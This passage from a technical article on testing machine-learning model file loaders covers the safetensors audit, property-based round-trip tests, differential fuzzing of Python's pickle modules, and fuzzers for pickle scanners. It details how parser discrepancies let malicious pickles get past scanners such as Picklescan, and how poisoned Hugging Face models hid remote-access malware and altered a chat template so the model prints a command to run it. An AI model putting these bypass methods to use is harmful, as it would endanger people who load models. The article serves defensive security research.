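Line coverage counts a line as covered once a test executes it. Most lines in a parser process valid files, and a check often has only one line that runs when it fails. If a function has 40 lines, including five one-line error returns, a test with one valid file executes the other 35 lines, or 87.5%, without making the function reject anything. The safetensors auditors found many such untested error returns in `read_metadata`, the function that reads the header.

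Coverage also doesn't reveal missing checks. The size calculation that can overflow takes up two lines, and loading any valid file that contains a tensor runs both. A coverage report would mark them as tested even if no test had supplied a number large enough to cause an overflow.

The fuzzers could have filled this gap, but the audit does not report how long they ran or how much code they reached. The format is difficult for a fuzzer that only mutates bytes, because the first eight bytes must match the length of a valid JSON header, and the numbers in that header must agree with one another. One of the medium-severity flaws also causes no crash during loading. A file with surplus data and a file with an empty data section both loaded normally, and the second caused a panic only when the program tried to access a tensor. A harness that only called the loading function would have recorded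 both as successes.

### The round-trip tests

The auditors wrote their Rust property test with proptest, a library similar to Hypothesis. Its generator builds only valid models:

1. It chooses how many tensors the model has, with a minimum of one.
2. It chooses a number type and a shape for each tensor.
3. It multiplies the dimensions by the size of the number type to get each tensor's length in bytes, and places the tensors end to end.
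4. It names the tensors t.0, t.1 and so on.

The test fills the data section with bytes that count from 0 to 255 and repeat. It then saves the model, loads it, and asserts that the number of names is unchanged and that every tensor has the same type, shape and bytes as before. It does this for 100 random models.

To make the test pass, the auditors had to assume that tensor positions never point outside the data and that every shape has at least one dimension and no zeros. The format's documentation did not state these rules at the time. Exposing such gaps in a specification is one reason to write a generator. The test can catch a writer that miscalculates a position or a reader that mixes up two number types, but like any round-trip test, it cannot catch a missing check in the loader.

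The fixed names also exclude `__metadata__`, a tensor name for which the round trip appears to fail. The format reserves this key for free-form text. In safetensors 0.7.0, the saving code in *tensor.rs* accepts a tensor with that name, but the loading code expects only strings under that key and would reject the resulting file. Randomly generated names would almost never include this 12-character string, so finding the problem takes a unit test written by someone who knows the format.

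The second round-trip test uses Hypothesis to generate a dictionary of NumPy arrays, saves and loads it, and compares the two dictionaries with `assert tensor_dict == deserialized_dict`. As printed, the test would fail on a correct library as soon as Hypothesis generated an array with more than one element. Python's dictionary comparison requires a single true or false for each pair of values, but NumPy compares arrays element by element and returns an array of results. NumPy raises an error when Python tries to convert several results into a single true or false.

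Arrays with one element have the opposite problem. NumPy treats an 8-bit 5 and a 64-bit 5 as equal, and it also ignores the difference between the shapes (1) and (1, 1), so the test would pass even if loading had changed the type or the shape. A correct version compares each property separately:

```python
assert loaded.keys() == saved.keys()
for name, array in saved.items():
    assert loaded[name].dtype == array.dtype
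    assert loaded[name].shape == array.shape
    assert loaded[name].tobytes() == array.tobytes()
```

Comparing bytes also avoids a false alarm with floating-point tensors, because a "not a number" value never equals itself.

The printed test may not even reach its assertion. It passes arrays to the low-level `serialize` function, which took plain dictionaries of tensor metadata until version 0.8.0, according to the release notes in GitHub's *Bump safetensors from 0.7.0 to 0.8.0* (2026). One of the test's stated assumptions, meant to exclude an empty tensor name, has no effect because it compares a dictionary's keys with a list, and Python never considers those equal. The mistake is harmless because the generator already excludes empty names. The auditors may well have run a different version of the test from the one they printed. Still, the example shows why tests, including those written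 by a language model, need review like any other code.

### A size calculation that wraps to zero

Among the medium-severity findings, the overflow is the one that best shows the limits of a round-trip test. The function `validate` calculated how many bytes each tensor should occupy and compared the result with the start and end positions in the header. Take a tensor of 32-bit numbers with the shape [2<sup>32</sup>, 2<sup>32</sup>]. The multiplication wraps around in 64 bits:

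elements = 2<sup>32</sup> × 2<sup>32</sup> = 2<sup>64</sup>, stored as 0

bytes = 0 × 4 = 0

If the header gives 0 as both the start and end of the tensor, the two sizes agree and the file passes. The program then has a tensor with no data, although its shape specifies 18 quintillion elements. In Rust, the program will probably panic when it tries to read a slice of the tensor.

Developers usually test with debug builds, which check for overflow, unlike optimised release builds. A single unit test with this shape would therefore have panicked immediately, but nobody had written one. The auditors' generator could not produce the shape either, and a comment in its code notes that overflow is impossible because the sizes are small. In version 0.7.0, the largest shape the same generator creates has seven dimensions of size seven, or 7<sup>7</sup> = 823,543 elements. The overflow threshold, 2<sup>64</sup>,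 is about 22 trillion times larger.

Raising these limits would not help. A round-trip test needs real data for every tensor it saves, and a tensor with 2<sup>64</sup> 32-bit numbers would take up 74 billion gigabytes. The test has to start from a file whose header is false, and it needs a different rule: for any byte string, the loader either returns an error or returns tensors whose elements all lie inside the buffer. It is not enough to check the start and end positions, because the empty range from 0 to 0 lies inside every buffer. The test has to recalculate the size from the shape without overflow. In Python, whose integers have no upper limit, it could look like this:

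```python
@given(headers(), st.binary(max_size=64))
def test_reject_or_fit(header, data):
    try:
        tensors = load(encode(header) + data)
    except SafetensorError:
        return
    end = 0
    for t in sorted(tensors, key=lambda t: (t.start, t.end)):
        assert t.start == end
        assert 8 * (t.end - t.start) == math.prod(t.shape) * t.bits
        end = t.end
    assert end == len(data)
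```

`headers()` generates tensor descriptions that may be false, and `encode` turns them into a length field and JSON. The first assertion in the loop rules out gaps and overlaps. The second catches the overflow, and the last one catches extra or missing data. The test therefore covers two of the audit's three medium-severity findings.

The test also finds the overflow quickly if the generator often picks extreme values. Suppose the generator describes one tensor of 32-bit numbers with two dimensions, and picks both dimensions and both positions from the list 0, 1, 2, 3, 2<sup>31</sup>, 2<sup>32</sup>, 2<sup>63</sup> and 2<sup>64</sup> − 1. Of the 64 possible shapes, 17 have a true size above zero that wraps around to zero bytes. The bug also needs both positions to be 0, which is true of one in 64 pairs. The test hits the bug about once in 241 files, and has a 98% chance of finding it in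 1,000 files.

The toy loader's stricter rule, that saving the loaded result must reproduce the file exactly, does not work for safetensors because the same tensors can have many valid headers, which can differ in padding or in the order of entries.

### Files with two valid readings

Besides causing crashes, the missing comparison with the file size let anyone append data to a safetensors file without making it invalid. Some formats, such as ZIP and PDF, tolerate unrelated data at the beginning, so one file could be both a safetensors model and a ZIP archive, which security researchers call a polyglot. Keras models are ZIP archives, so one program could load a polyglot as a harmless safetensors model and another could load it as a Keras model with a backdoor. The auditors built polyglots with four formats and packed them into their report, which is both a PDF and a ZIP file.

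The auditors also described a second method that needs no appended data. Many formats begin with a fixed signature, and a safetensors file begins with the length of its header, so an attacker can choose a length whose bytes match another format's signature. The 100 MB limit on header size makes this harder. For example, a file that began with the letters GGUF would need a header of more than a billion bytes. The auditors recommended adding a signature and a version number to the format, but Hugging Face's documentation still describes a file that starts with the header length.

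As with the toy loader, neither a round-trip test nor a crash oracle detects the appended data. This problem has occurred in practice with GGUF files. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories and found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads. Two of them contained a Windows remote-access program after the last tensor. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that model runtimes never read this part of the file. The attacker later changed the chat template to make the model print a command to unpack and run the program. A loader that rejected surplus data would have refused both files, although an attacker could also hide a program inside an ordinary tensor.

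Two programs could also load different models from the same safetensors file if its JSON header lists a tensor name twice. The JSON standard does not specify what a parser should do with duplicate names. Python's built-in parser keeps the last entry, while a popular Go parser uses the first.

The auditors wrote that the official library rejects duplicate tensor names because serde, the Rust library it uses for JSON, rejects them. The code of version 0.7.0 makes this doubtful, because it collects the tensor entries in a hash map, and serde by default keeps the last value when a key occurs twice in a map. The loader would still reject the file if the lost entry left a gap in the data, but the file would probably load if both entries described the same bytes with different shapes. No test in *tensor.rs* covers duplicate names.

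### What "resolved" meant

Trail of Bits counted nine of the ten findings as resolved in April 2023, but three of the nine fixes only added text. Hugging Face documented the JSON rules and the handling of infinities, and added a warning to the conversion tool.

That tool read PyTorch files using `torch.load` without the `weights_only` option, which restricts what a pickle file can do, so it would have run any code in the files it converted. The auditors left the severity undetermined because they did not know whether Hugging Face used the script on its own servers. They suggested adding a warning first, then either using `weights_only` or removing the script as a lasting solution. A warning helps someone running the script by hand, but it does not protect an automated service that confirms every prompt. No test of the safetensors parser would have revealed this flaw, because the tool loads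 the PyTorch file before it writes any safetensors data.

The unresolved finding concerned tensors with a dimension of zero. Hugging Face first made the library reject them, as the auditors had advised, but reversed the change after discovering that PyTorch and other libraries produce such tensors. The auditors' test assumed that no dimension was zero, so it could not have revealed that the stricter rule would break real models. A collection of existing model files would have been a better test of that change.

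### The library's tests today

The tests in version 0.7.0, released in November 2025, address most of the gap the auditors described. Reading a file can fail with ten errors, and hand-written tests trigger nine of them. One test appends text to a valid file and also tries a file with two bytes missing. Another uses two shapes that cause an overflow, one when multiplying the dimensions and one when multiplying by the size of the number type. The remaining error occurs when a tensor uses a number type smaller than a byte and does not fill a whole number of bytes. A test triggers that error, but through a different function.

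The round-trip test is largely the one from the audit, but it now runs 20 cases instead of 100 and also checks that each tensor starts at a suitable memory address. Its generator omits one of the library's 20 number types, an 8-bit format called F8_E8M0. The generator still excludes zeros and empty shapes, although the loader accepts both and a hand-written test covers each. No test in *tensor.rs* generates malformed files.

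Testing the rejection property in a debug build would still reveal a missing overflow check in the loader. After checking the tensors, the loader adds the end offset of the last tensor, the eight bytes of the length field and the length of the header, and compares the sum with the file size. If a header lists eight tensors of 2<sup>61</sup> − 1 bytes each, the last one ends at 2<sup>64</sup> − 8, and adding 8 overflows. A debug build would panic instead of returning an error. A release build still rejects the file, because the wrapped sum could match the file size only if the file really contained that much data.

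Version 0.8.0 followed on 9 June 2026, according to the package listing by Patry, Georges and De Kok. It fixed a bug that returned wrong data without raising an error. When a program asked for every eighth column of a tensor, some of the library's loading routes ignored the step and returned all the columns. The bug did not appear on the usual route for PyTorch users, because PyTorch did the slicing itself. A round-trip test that loads whole tensors cannot find such a bug. A property test could find it by slicing a tensor through the library, slicing a fully loaded copy with NumPy, and checking that the results match.

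The same release officially allows spaces before the JSON header. The published format requires the header to begin with an opening brace, but the developers had disabled the check for this in the 0.7.0 code. A parser that strictly follows the specification would therefore reject some files that the official library loads.

### Reports from bug hunters

Several individuals have posted vulnerability reports about safetensors loaders on Hugging Face, some of them for huntr's bounty programme. These reports vary in quality, and none includes a reply from the maintainers. Gachara (2026), in *safetensors-poc*, found the [2<sup>32</sup>, 2<sup>32</sup>] overflow again in May 2026, this time in `TensorView::new`. The 2023 repair added overflow checks to `validate`, but `TensorView::new` performs the same calculation without them. Gachara rates the bug as highly severe, but a shape read from a file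 must first pass the checked calculation in `validate`, so a malicious file alone should not trigger it. A program would have to get the shape from another untrusted source.

PhonkAlphabet argues in *Vulnerability Report* that a header with 100,000 tensor entries can exhaust a server's processor and memory. The 100 MB limit would not stop such a header, which needs only about 6 MB at 60 bytes per entry. But the report gives no measurements of time or memory, so it does not establish that such a header causes a serious delay.

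Other programs that read the format have repeated mistakes that the official library no longer makes. *fastsafetensors header DoS* describes a loader that stops with an unexpected Python error if the header contains an unknown number type. *Integer Overflow in safetensors-cpp Enables Heap Buffer Overflow via Malicious Model Files* reports that an independent C++ library multiplies dimensions without checking for overflow. That library accepts a small file that the official one rejects, so differential testing with overflowing shapes would have exposed the bug. The consequences can also be worse in C++. In the report's demonstration, a program reserved memory for the wrapped size, looped over the dimensions in the header and wrote past the end of its buffer. The reporter wrote that program for the demonstration and names no real application that behaves this way. Loaders for GGUF and ExecuTorch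 have had similar overflows.

The C++ project also has a newer C interface, from December 2025, with a function that correctly checks tensor positions and sizes. According to *safetensors-cpp (syoyo) heap-buffer-overflow READ in csafetensors_get_tensor_data PoC*, only the project's unit tests call that function, so a program that loads a malformed file without running the check itself can read beyond the end of the data. The unit tests pass because the check works, even though the loading functions never run it. The project's fuzzer could have revealed this omission, but it covers only the older interface.

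## Differential fuzzing of Python's pickle implementations

When two safetensors parsers give different results for the same file, the format's specification usually shows which one is wrong. Pickle has no specification, so the format is defined by the three separate pieces of code that read pickle files in CPython, the standard version of Python. Applegate and Kellas (2026), in *PICKLEFUZZER*, ran generated pickles through all three and recorded where the results differed. They also had a researcher search the same code by hand for 60 hours, which allows a direct comparison of fuzzing with manual review.

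### Three readers without a specification

Two of Python's three pickle implementations are loaders. The `pickle` module contains one written in Python, and `_pickle` contains a faster one written in C, which Python normally tries first. The third, `pickletools`, is a disassembler that lists the opcodes in a file without executing them.

Python's documentation describes the lack of an external standard as an advantage, because no outside rules restrict what pickle can store. Pickle's own rules are in code and comments. According to a comment in CPython's C loader, developers must keep its opcodes in step with the Python implementation, and the opcodes are documented in `pickletools`. Belopolsky (2010), in *Update pickle opcode documentation in pickletools for 3.x*, asked for that documentation to be updated for Python 3. The request was still open when the project moved its bug tracker to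 GitHub.

Pickle's developers also add new opcodes while still supporting the old ones, so that old pickles stay readable forever, according to a comment in CPython's source. Each loader therefore has to handle numbers stored as text, as in the first version of the format, alongside the newer binary opcodes. Keeping the loaders aligned by hand has not always worked. *Added support for BINBYTES8 opcode in Python implementation of unpickler* (Storchaka, 2015) gave the Python loader a missing opcode for long byte strings. The same change stopped the C loader from ignoring half of certain 64-bit lengths on 32-bit machines.

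These differences matter for security because the model scanners Picklescan and ModelScan use `pickletools` to parse pickles and look for dangerous imports. If `pickletools` raises an exception on a file that a loader accepts, the scanner can stop before it reaches the dangerous import, which the loader will still execute. Applegate and Kellas cite malicious models on Hugging Face that had already exploited such a gap. Bugs in a scanner's own code can have the same effect, but this fault is in the library the scanner relies on.

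Fickling, the analysis tool that Trail of Bits introduced in 2021, has its own pickle machine, which works out symbolically what a file would do. This machine could interpret a file differently from the loaders, and PickleFuzzer did not compare it with them. Applegate and Kellas list Fickling among the tools that use `pickletools` to parse opcodes, so parsing errors in that module could also affect it.

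### Generation, execution and comparison

PickleFuzzer repeats three phases until its time runs out. In the first, it generates a pickle. Applegate and Kellas had to write the grammar for this themselves, so they read the three implementations and sorted the opcodes by their arguments:

- no argument;
- an argument of fixed length;
- a length, followed by that many bytes;
- text that runs until a delimiter, usually the end of the line.

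The generator chooses up to 20 random opcodes, gives each a random valid argument and appends STOP. It also varies two settings passed to the loader, the text encoding for strings (UTF-8, UTF-16, ASCII or Latin-1) and the supply of "out-of-band" buffers, which let a pickle refer to large data that the program passes separately.

Each opcode is well formed, but the sequence may not make sense. Many random programs try to take an object from an empty stack, which makes both loaders fail and reveals nothing. Cisco AI Defense's *Pickle Fuzzer*, a separate tool, avoids this by simulating the stack and memo while it generates a file.

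In the second phase, PickleFuzzer passes the pickle to all three modules, inside a container with a fixed operating system and Python 3.13.0. Imports of randomly named modules would usually fail, and a real function could change the environment for later tests. Applegate and Kellas still kept the import opcodes, because omitting them would leave an important part of pickle untested. They patched `find_class`, the method that looks up names, to return one of three harmless stand-ins: a function that does nothing, a class with no attributes or an instance of that class. A hash of the requested names determines the choice, so both loaders always receive the same stand-in.

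In the third phase, PickleFuzzer first checks whether some modules raised an exception while others did not. It ignores the type of exception because CPython's modules often raise different types for the same mistake, and comparing them would cause many false alarms. For the two loaders, it also compares the final contents of the stack, the memo and the "metastack", which holds the parts of the stack that the loader sets aside when it reaches a MARK opcode. A loader normally returns only the top object on the stack, so Applegate and Kellas patched both loaders to return all three structures. Without these patches, PickleFuzzer would miss cases where the loaders return the same object but hold different values in their memos.

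Comparing the contents directly can miss differences because `True` equals `1` in Python. PickleFuzzer therefore converts everything to text first and removes memory addresses, which change between runs. This allowed it to detect that the C loader sometimes produced a boolean where the Python loader produced an integer. The conversion may also hide differences because, by default, the text form of a Python object contains its class and address but not its attributes, so objects with different attributes could appear identical.

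Kallus and Smith (2023) had used a similar approach in *dippy_gram* to test parsers for web addresses. Earlier coverage-guided differential fuzzers compared only the programs' exit codes, and Kallus and Smith also compared the programs' output. PickleFuzzer goes further by examining internal state, but it has no coverage guidance.

### The discrepancies

The main campaign ran for 168 hours with six worker processes. It produced more than 42 million pickles, about 70 a second, that caused an error in some modules but not in others. It also produced 1,500 that left different contents in storage. After PickleFuzzer removed duplicate errors and people sorted the storage differences by hand, 13 distinct discrepancies remained. The fuzzer had found all of them within six minutes, and half within two seconds.

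To save memory, this campaign limited numbers written as text to 10 digits, byte strings to 300 bytes and memo positions to fairly small values. A second, 12-hour campaign allowed 25 digits, byte strings of up to 6 GB and any memo position. Within ten minutes it found one more discrepancy, almost certainly the C loader's excessive memory use with large memo positions, which the first campaign's limits were meant to avoid.

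The table lists these 14 discrepancies and four that only the manual search found. The "Scanner risk" column shows which ones Applegate and Kellas marked as useful for bypassing scanners, and the last column gives each one's status when they published the paper in May 2026.

| Cause | Module that differs | Search that found it | Scanner risk | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaders infer the base of a text integer; `pickletools` assumes base 10 | `pickletools` | Both | Yes | Fixed |
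| C loader ends text arguments at a null byte; the others raise an error | C loader | Both | Yes | Open |
| `pickletools` mishandles the encoding of some strings | `pickletools` | Both | Yes | Fixed |
| `pickletools` rejects a second value at the same memo position | `pickletools` | Both | Yes | Fixed |
| C loader accepts string lengths that the others read as negative | C loader | Manual | Yes | Fixed |
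| `pickletools` rejects files that leave objects on the stack | `pickletools` | Both | No | Not fixed |
| C loader reads some integers as booleans | C loader | Both | No | Fixed |
| Python loader raises an error when it has to add an empty group of items | Python loader | Both | No | Fixed |
| Large memo positions exhaust the C loader's memory | C loader | Both | No | Fixed |
| C loader requires a tuple of arguments for a new object; the others accept any iterable | C loader | Both | No | Not fixed |
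| C loader requires all the bytes that a frame announces; the others accept fewer | C loader | Both | No | Not fixed |
| C loader rejects spaces in a text decimal | C loader | Fuzzer | No | Open |
| C loader tests differently for an empty object state | C loader | Fuzzer | No | Open |
| C loader requires a tuple of arguments for a function call | C loader | Fuzzer | No | Open |
| C loader requires a dictionary for an object's slot values | C loader | Fuzzer | No | Open |
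| C loader limits the size of a text memo position | C loader | Manual | No | Not fixed |
| Python loader rejects an opcode and argument split across frames | Python loader | Manual | No | Not fixed |
| Python loader rejects overlapping frames | Python loader | Manual | No | Not fixed |

Applegate and Kellas called a discrepancy critical if `pickletools` raised an error on a file that at least one loader accepted. They counted four critical discrepancies among the 14 the fuzzer found. For the integer discrepancy, they built a test file that ran a shell command in both loaders. Picklescan printed a parsing error, then a summary listing zero scanned files, zero infected files and zero dangerous imports. An attentive person might notice that no files had been scanned, but an automated check for infected files would not. Applegate and Kellas reported all four critical discrepancies to huntr,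 which paid a $750 bounty.

The paper's table marks five discrepancies as scanner risks. The manual search found all five, and the fuzzer found all but the one about string lengths.

Applegate and Kellas mark the discrepancy about objects left on the stack as harmless without giving a reason. This is questionable, because that discrepancy also makes `pickletools` fail on files that both loaders accept. Whether a scanner fails on leftover objects or repeated memo positions depends on which `pickletools` function it uses. The function `dis`, which prints a full disassembly, checks for both, but `genops`, which only lists opcodes, checks for neither, so a scanner built on `genops` would not fail on them. The paper shows a working bypass only for the integer discrepancy.

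### Sixty hours of manual review

The manual reviewer had experience auditing Python programs and had not seen the fuzzer's results. The reviewer found 14 discrepancies in about 60 hours. The fuzzer also found ten of them.

The fuzzer found 14 discrepancies in minutes and the manual review found 14 in 60 hours, but the fuzzer's time excludes the work of building it. Applegate and Kellas first studied the three implementations to write the grammar, then wrote about 1,400 lines of Python, patched the modules with another 150 lines and sorted some of the results by hand. The fuzzer's main advantage comes with repeated use, since testing a new version of Python needs only small patches and a few minutes of computing, while a reviewer would have to read the changed code again. The study had only one reviewer, so it cannot show how much the manual result would vary from person to person.

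The four discrepancies that only the fuzzer found are small differences in what the C loader accepts. Two concern the type of an argument, one concerns spaces in a number, and one the test for an empty value. These are easy to miss when reading the two versions of the code side by side, because each looks reasonable. The reviewer noticed that the C loader requires a tuple when it creates an object, but missed that it also requires one for function calls.

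The fuzzer missed four discrepancies for different reasons. Two involve very large numbers, which Applegate and Kellas say the fuzzer never happened to generate. The discrepancy about string lengths comes from a four-byte field that the Python loader reads as signed and the C loader read as unsigned, so lengths of 2<sup>31</sup> or more are negative in the Python loader. According to CPython's bug report, a file that exposes this discrepancy has to be about 2 GB. The campaigns had 12 GB of memory for six workers, an average of 2 GB each, which left little room for such a file.

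A file with a false length and no data after it would have been far smaller, but PickleFuzzer could not have detected the bug with it. The Python loader would have rejected the negative length and the C loader would have run out of data, so both would have raised exceptions, and PickleFuzzer ignores differences between exceptions. The regression test that CPython added with the fix can use a five-byte file because it checks for a specific error message.

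It is harder to explain why the fuzzer didn't report the other large-number case. The C loader cannot handle a text memo position of 2<sup>63</sup> (a 19-digit number) or more, and the second campaign allowed up to 25 digits, so the fuzzer could have generated such a position. It may have triggered the discrepancy but discarded it as a duplicate of the out-of-memory errors that large memo positions also caused in the C loader.

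The last two missed discrepancies involve frames, which newer pickles use to record how many bytes follow so that a loader can read them together. The differences appear only when the recorded length matches the size of the program in a precise way. Applegate and Kellas put the chance of this at about one in 256, which seems too high to explain why the fuzzer missed both. Even if only one in a hundred of the 42 million pickles recorded during fuzzing contained a frame, more than 1,600 should have met the condition. The real chance was probably much lower. A frame's length is stored in eight bytes, and if the generator filled them uniformly at random, a value below 256 would come up about once in 72 quadrillion attempts. A generator that often chose lengths close to the actual size would have removed this obstacle.

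### Estimating what both searches missed

Two searches covered the same code, so the overlap in their findings gives a rough estimate of the total number of discrepancies. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. Biologists mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked to estimate the population. Applegate and Kellas do not make this calculation, but their counts are enough for it.

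The fuzzer found ten of the reviewer's 14 discrepancies, or 71%. If it also found 71% of all the discrepancies, the total is:

14 × 14 / 10 = 19.6

The two searches together found 14 + 14 − 10 = 18, so by this estimate they missed only one or two. A standard correction for small samples leaves the estimated total almost unchanged, at 19.5.

The calculation assumes that all discrepancies are equally easy to find and that the two methods find them independently. Some discrepancies are much easier to find than others, though, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 50 discrepancies. Ten are so easy that both methods always find them, and each method independently has a 10% chance of finding each of the other 40. On average, each search would find 14, and they would share 10.4. The formula would then give 14 × 14 / 10.4, or about 19, instead of 50. The published counts are therefore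 compatible with a total of 20 and with a total of more than 40.

A different kind of dependence pushes the estimate up. The reviewer was better at spotting size limits, and the fuzzer at spotting strict type checks. Methods with different strengths share fewer findings than independent searches would, and a smaller overlap raises the formula's estimate of undiscovered cases. Eighteen discrepancies are too few to tell which bias is larger. For the five with a marked scanner risk, the formula gives 5 × 4 / 4 = 5, which implies that none remain undiscovered, but it always implies this when one search finds everything the other does.

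The timing of the fuzzer's discoveries suggests that it found mostly easy cases. The main campaign ran for nearly a week but found nothing new after the first six minutes. The pickles that exposed discrepancies needed only one to five opcodes, 2.4 on average. If the generator picks each of pickle's 67 opcodes other than STOP equally often, a particular sequence of two comes up about once in 4,500 attempts, and a particular sequence of five about once in 1.35 billion. The fuzzer therefore runs through the short sequences almost immediately, but it may never generate longer ones that also need an unusual argument.

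Relaxing the generator's limits produced a new discrepancy within minutes, while running it longer unchanged would probably have found nothing. Applegate and Kellas suggest generating starting files from their grammar and mutating them with a coverage-guided fuzzer. The mutations would also produce malformed pickles, which PickleFuzzer never tests. An attacker's file doesn't need to be well formed, because a loader executes opcodes as it reads them and may run a harmful function before it reaches the malformed part.

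### Agreement on the wrong behaviour

Comparing implementations cannot reveal a mistake that they all share. CPython's commit from December 2025 repaired three related memory flaws. In the first, the C loader stored the memo as one continuous array, so a single opcode with a large memo position could make it reserve an enormous amount of memory. The Python loader does not store its memo this way, so the results differed and both searches found the problem. In the other two, a small file could state a huge length and make the loader reserve that much memory before reading any data. The commit message describes only the memo flaw as specific to the C loader. If both loaders run out of memory on the same file, a differential test finds no difference. PickleFuzzer also ignores differences in time and memory use, because the C loader is supposed to be faster and use less memory.

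The comparison can also miss mistakes in a single loader. In November 2024, CPython's developers added tests that catch a memory leak in the BUILD opcode, which sets an object's state. A leak raises no exception and leaves the stack and memo unchanged. PickleFuzzer tests only reading, but the commit history also shows differences in writing. Until December 2023, for instance, the Python version failed to reuse its stored copy of certain strings when saving them in the oldest format.

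Most importantly, all three modules can agree on a malicious pickle, and PickleFuzzer's harmless stand-ins remove any effect that could have exposed it. The method tests whether a scanner and a loader read the same instructions, not whether the scanner classifies them correctly.

### Which module to change

Without a specification, a discrepancy does not show which module is wrong. The C loader disagreed with the other two modules in nine of the fuzzer's 14 cases, but a majority vote would be a poor way to decide, as the integer discrepancy shows. That discrepancy comes from a May 1996 change, *Set the base for atoi() and atol() to 0* (van Rossum, 1996), which made the loader infer a number's base from its prefix, as Python does for source code. `pickletools` assumes base 10, so it was in the minority, but CPython's *Change pickle code to base 10 for load_long and load_int*, merged in December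 2024, changed both loaders to match it.

Developers had known for years that integers could load inconsistently. Storchaka (2015), in *Discrepancy in unpickling integers with protocol 0*, noted that Python's two loaders could give different results for the same data. Other versions of Python were also inconsistent. PyPy, for example, read a number with a leading zero as 10 after one opcode and as 8 after another. Storchaka closed the report as "not a bug" because the difference was unlikely to be a larger vulnerability than unpickling itself. That argument is fair if a program is going to load the file anyway, but it is weaker when people use a scan to decide whether to load the file, because the difference can then turn a warning into a clean result.

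By May 2026, CPython's developers had fixed seven of the 18 discrepancies, left six unfixed and still had five open. Applegate and Kellas explain that some fixes needed extra checks that the maintainers did not think worthwhile, and that other reports were waiting in a long queue. The six unfixed cases include all three differences in how the loaders handle frames. None of the six has a marked scanner risk, so the maintainers' choices mostly fit the paper's ranking. The maintainers already knew of at least one discrepancy, which a third party had reported in CPython's *pickletools.dis() doesn't allow redefinition of memo items while pickle itself doesn't mind* (2024).

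Who a repair protects depends on whether it changes `pickletools` or the loaders. The encoding repair, listed in CPython's release notes, changed `pickletools`, so a site that scans models could protect all its users by updating its own copy of Python. The integer repair changed the loaders, so it protects only people who load models with an updated version. When Applegate and Kellas ran their demonstration on a May 2025 build of Python 3.12.10, the file still executed its command, five months after the repair had entered CPython's main code.

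Of the discrepancies with a marked scanner risk, only the null-byte one remained open in May 2026. A scanner can close this gap without waiting for a fix by blocking every file that causes a parsing error. This also covers any undiscovered discrepancy in which `pickletools` fails and a loader succeeds, but it blocks some harmless files that `pickletools` cannot read. A file that `pickletools` and the loader both read without an error but interpret differently could still get past the scanner.

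## Fuzzing the scanners that check model files before loading

A scanner can miss a malicious model even when it interprets every opcode in the file as the loader does. The scanner's own code for tracking objects and assessing imports can crash, lose information or rely on an incomplete list.

### How a pickle scanner works

A pickle scanner reads the opcodes in a file without executing them and collects the name of every function or other object the file would import. This is easy for a GLOBAL opcode, but for STACK_GLOBAL the scanner has to work out which strings earlier opcodes left on the stack, and some may have come from the memo. A scanner therefore needs at least a rough copy of the pickle machine's stack and memo.

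The scanner then looks up each name in a list. Picklescan's contributor instructions on GitHub describe two lists, an allowlist of harmless names and a denylist of dangerous ones. If a name is on neither list, Picklescan labels it "suspicious" but does not count it as a problem, according to Fluid Attacks' *Lack of data validation In picklescan*. Picklescan's PyPI page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, demonstrates a scan of a model that imports `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. Picklescan reports one scanned file, one infected file and one dangerous import.

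According to PyPI's *Fickling* page, Fickling translates the pickle into an equivalent Python program and analyses that program without running it. One check looks for dangerous imports. Another flags function calls whose results the program never uses, since an attacker may want only the side effect of the call. Fickling then gives the file a rating such as LIKELY_SAFE, SUSPICIOUS or OVERTLY_MALICIOUS. Programs can also call `fickling.load`, which checks a file and loads it only if the check finds nothing malicious.

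Hugging Face runs some scanners on its own site and tags files that the scanners flag as unsafe, according to Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025). A bug in one of those scanners can therefore affect everyone who relies on the tags.

### Cisco's pickle-fuzzer

Developers often test scanners with known malicious files, which cover only the tricks they already know about. Cisco, a network equipment company that also sells a model scanner, wrote pickle-fuzzer to generate stranger files automatically. Garg and Risher describe the method in *Breaking the Jar*. The fuzzer keeps a simulated stack and memo and builds each pickle one opcode at a time:

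1. It lists the opcodes that are valid for the chosen pickle version and the current stack and memo.
2. It picks one of them at random.
3. It may mutate the opcode's argument.
4. It writes the opcode to the file and updates the simulated stack and memo.
5. It repeats these steps until the pickle reaches the desired size.

When the stack is empty, for example, the list leaves out REDUCE because there is no function to call. PickleFuzzer, the tool used to compare Python's three pickle modules, ignores the stack and chooses at most 20 opcodes. Cisco's tool writes 60 to 300 by default, at about 10,000 pickles a second on one processor core, according to Cisco AI Defense. Its longer files are more likely to trigger faults that appear only after a scanner has processed many opcodes.

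Cisco first ran the fuzzer on its own scanner and quickly found two faults. One was in how the scanner handled the memo, where a pickle stores objects to fetch later by key. The scanner looked up keys without checking that they existed, so a missing key made it crash or stop before finishing its analysis. A loader also stops at a missing key, but only after executing any harmful calls earlier in the file.

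The other fault involved byte arrays, Python sequences of bytes that a program can change. The scanner collected import names in a Python set, which accepts only "hashable" values, such as strings but not byte arrays. If a pickle stored a byte array in the memo and the scanner later treated it as part of an import name, adding it to the set caused an error.

Garg and Risher then tested Picklescan, Fickling and ModelScan and found similar faults, although only some of the scanners put byte arrays in a set. Fickling 0.1.5 and Picklescan 0.0.32 include fixes for these faults, but Cisco reports no fix for ModelScan.

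Cisco also uploaded one file for each fault to Hugging Face. ClamAV, a general antivirus program, flagged both files as suspicious, while other scanners on the site remained "Queued" indefinitely. Those scanners may have crashed on the files, but two uploads are too few to rule out an ordinary delay.

The results show that the fuzzer can find real faults, but not how much better it is than other methods. Cisco doesn't report the number of files tested, the failure rate or a comparison with a fuzzer that mutates bytes at random. It also has a commercial interest, though fixes by two independent projects support its main findings. A controlled comparison would run both kinds of fuzzer for the same time on the old versions of the scanners and count the distinct faults each finds.

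The tool also needs careful setup. A generator that always followed its simulated memo would never produce a reference to a missing key, so that fault probably came from a mutated argument. Mutations are optional, and a tester who leaves them off might not find the fault. The sample harness in the documentation catches every Python exception and continues. That is reasonable for a loader, which should raise an exception when it gets a bad file, but a tester who used the same code with a scanner would miss both of Cisco's faults, since both cause ordinary Python exceptions.

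The documentation also shows how to run the fuzzer automatically whenever a developer proposes a change, generating 200 pickles each time. By the 3/*n* rule, 200 pickles without a failure would still be compatible with a failure rate as high as 1.5%. One core could generate 600,000 pickles in a minute, although the scanner would need more time to read them.

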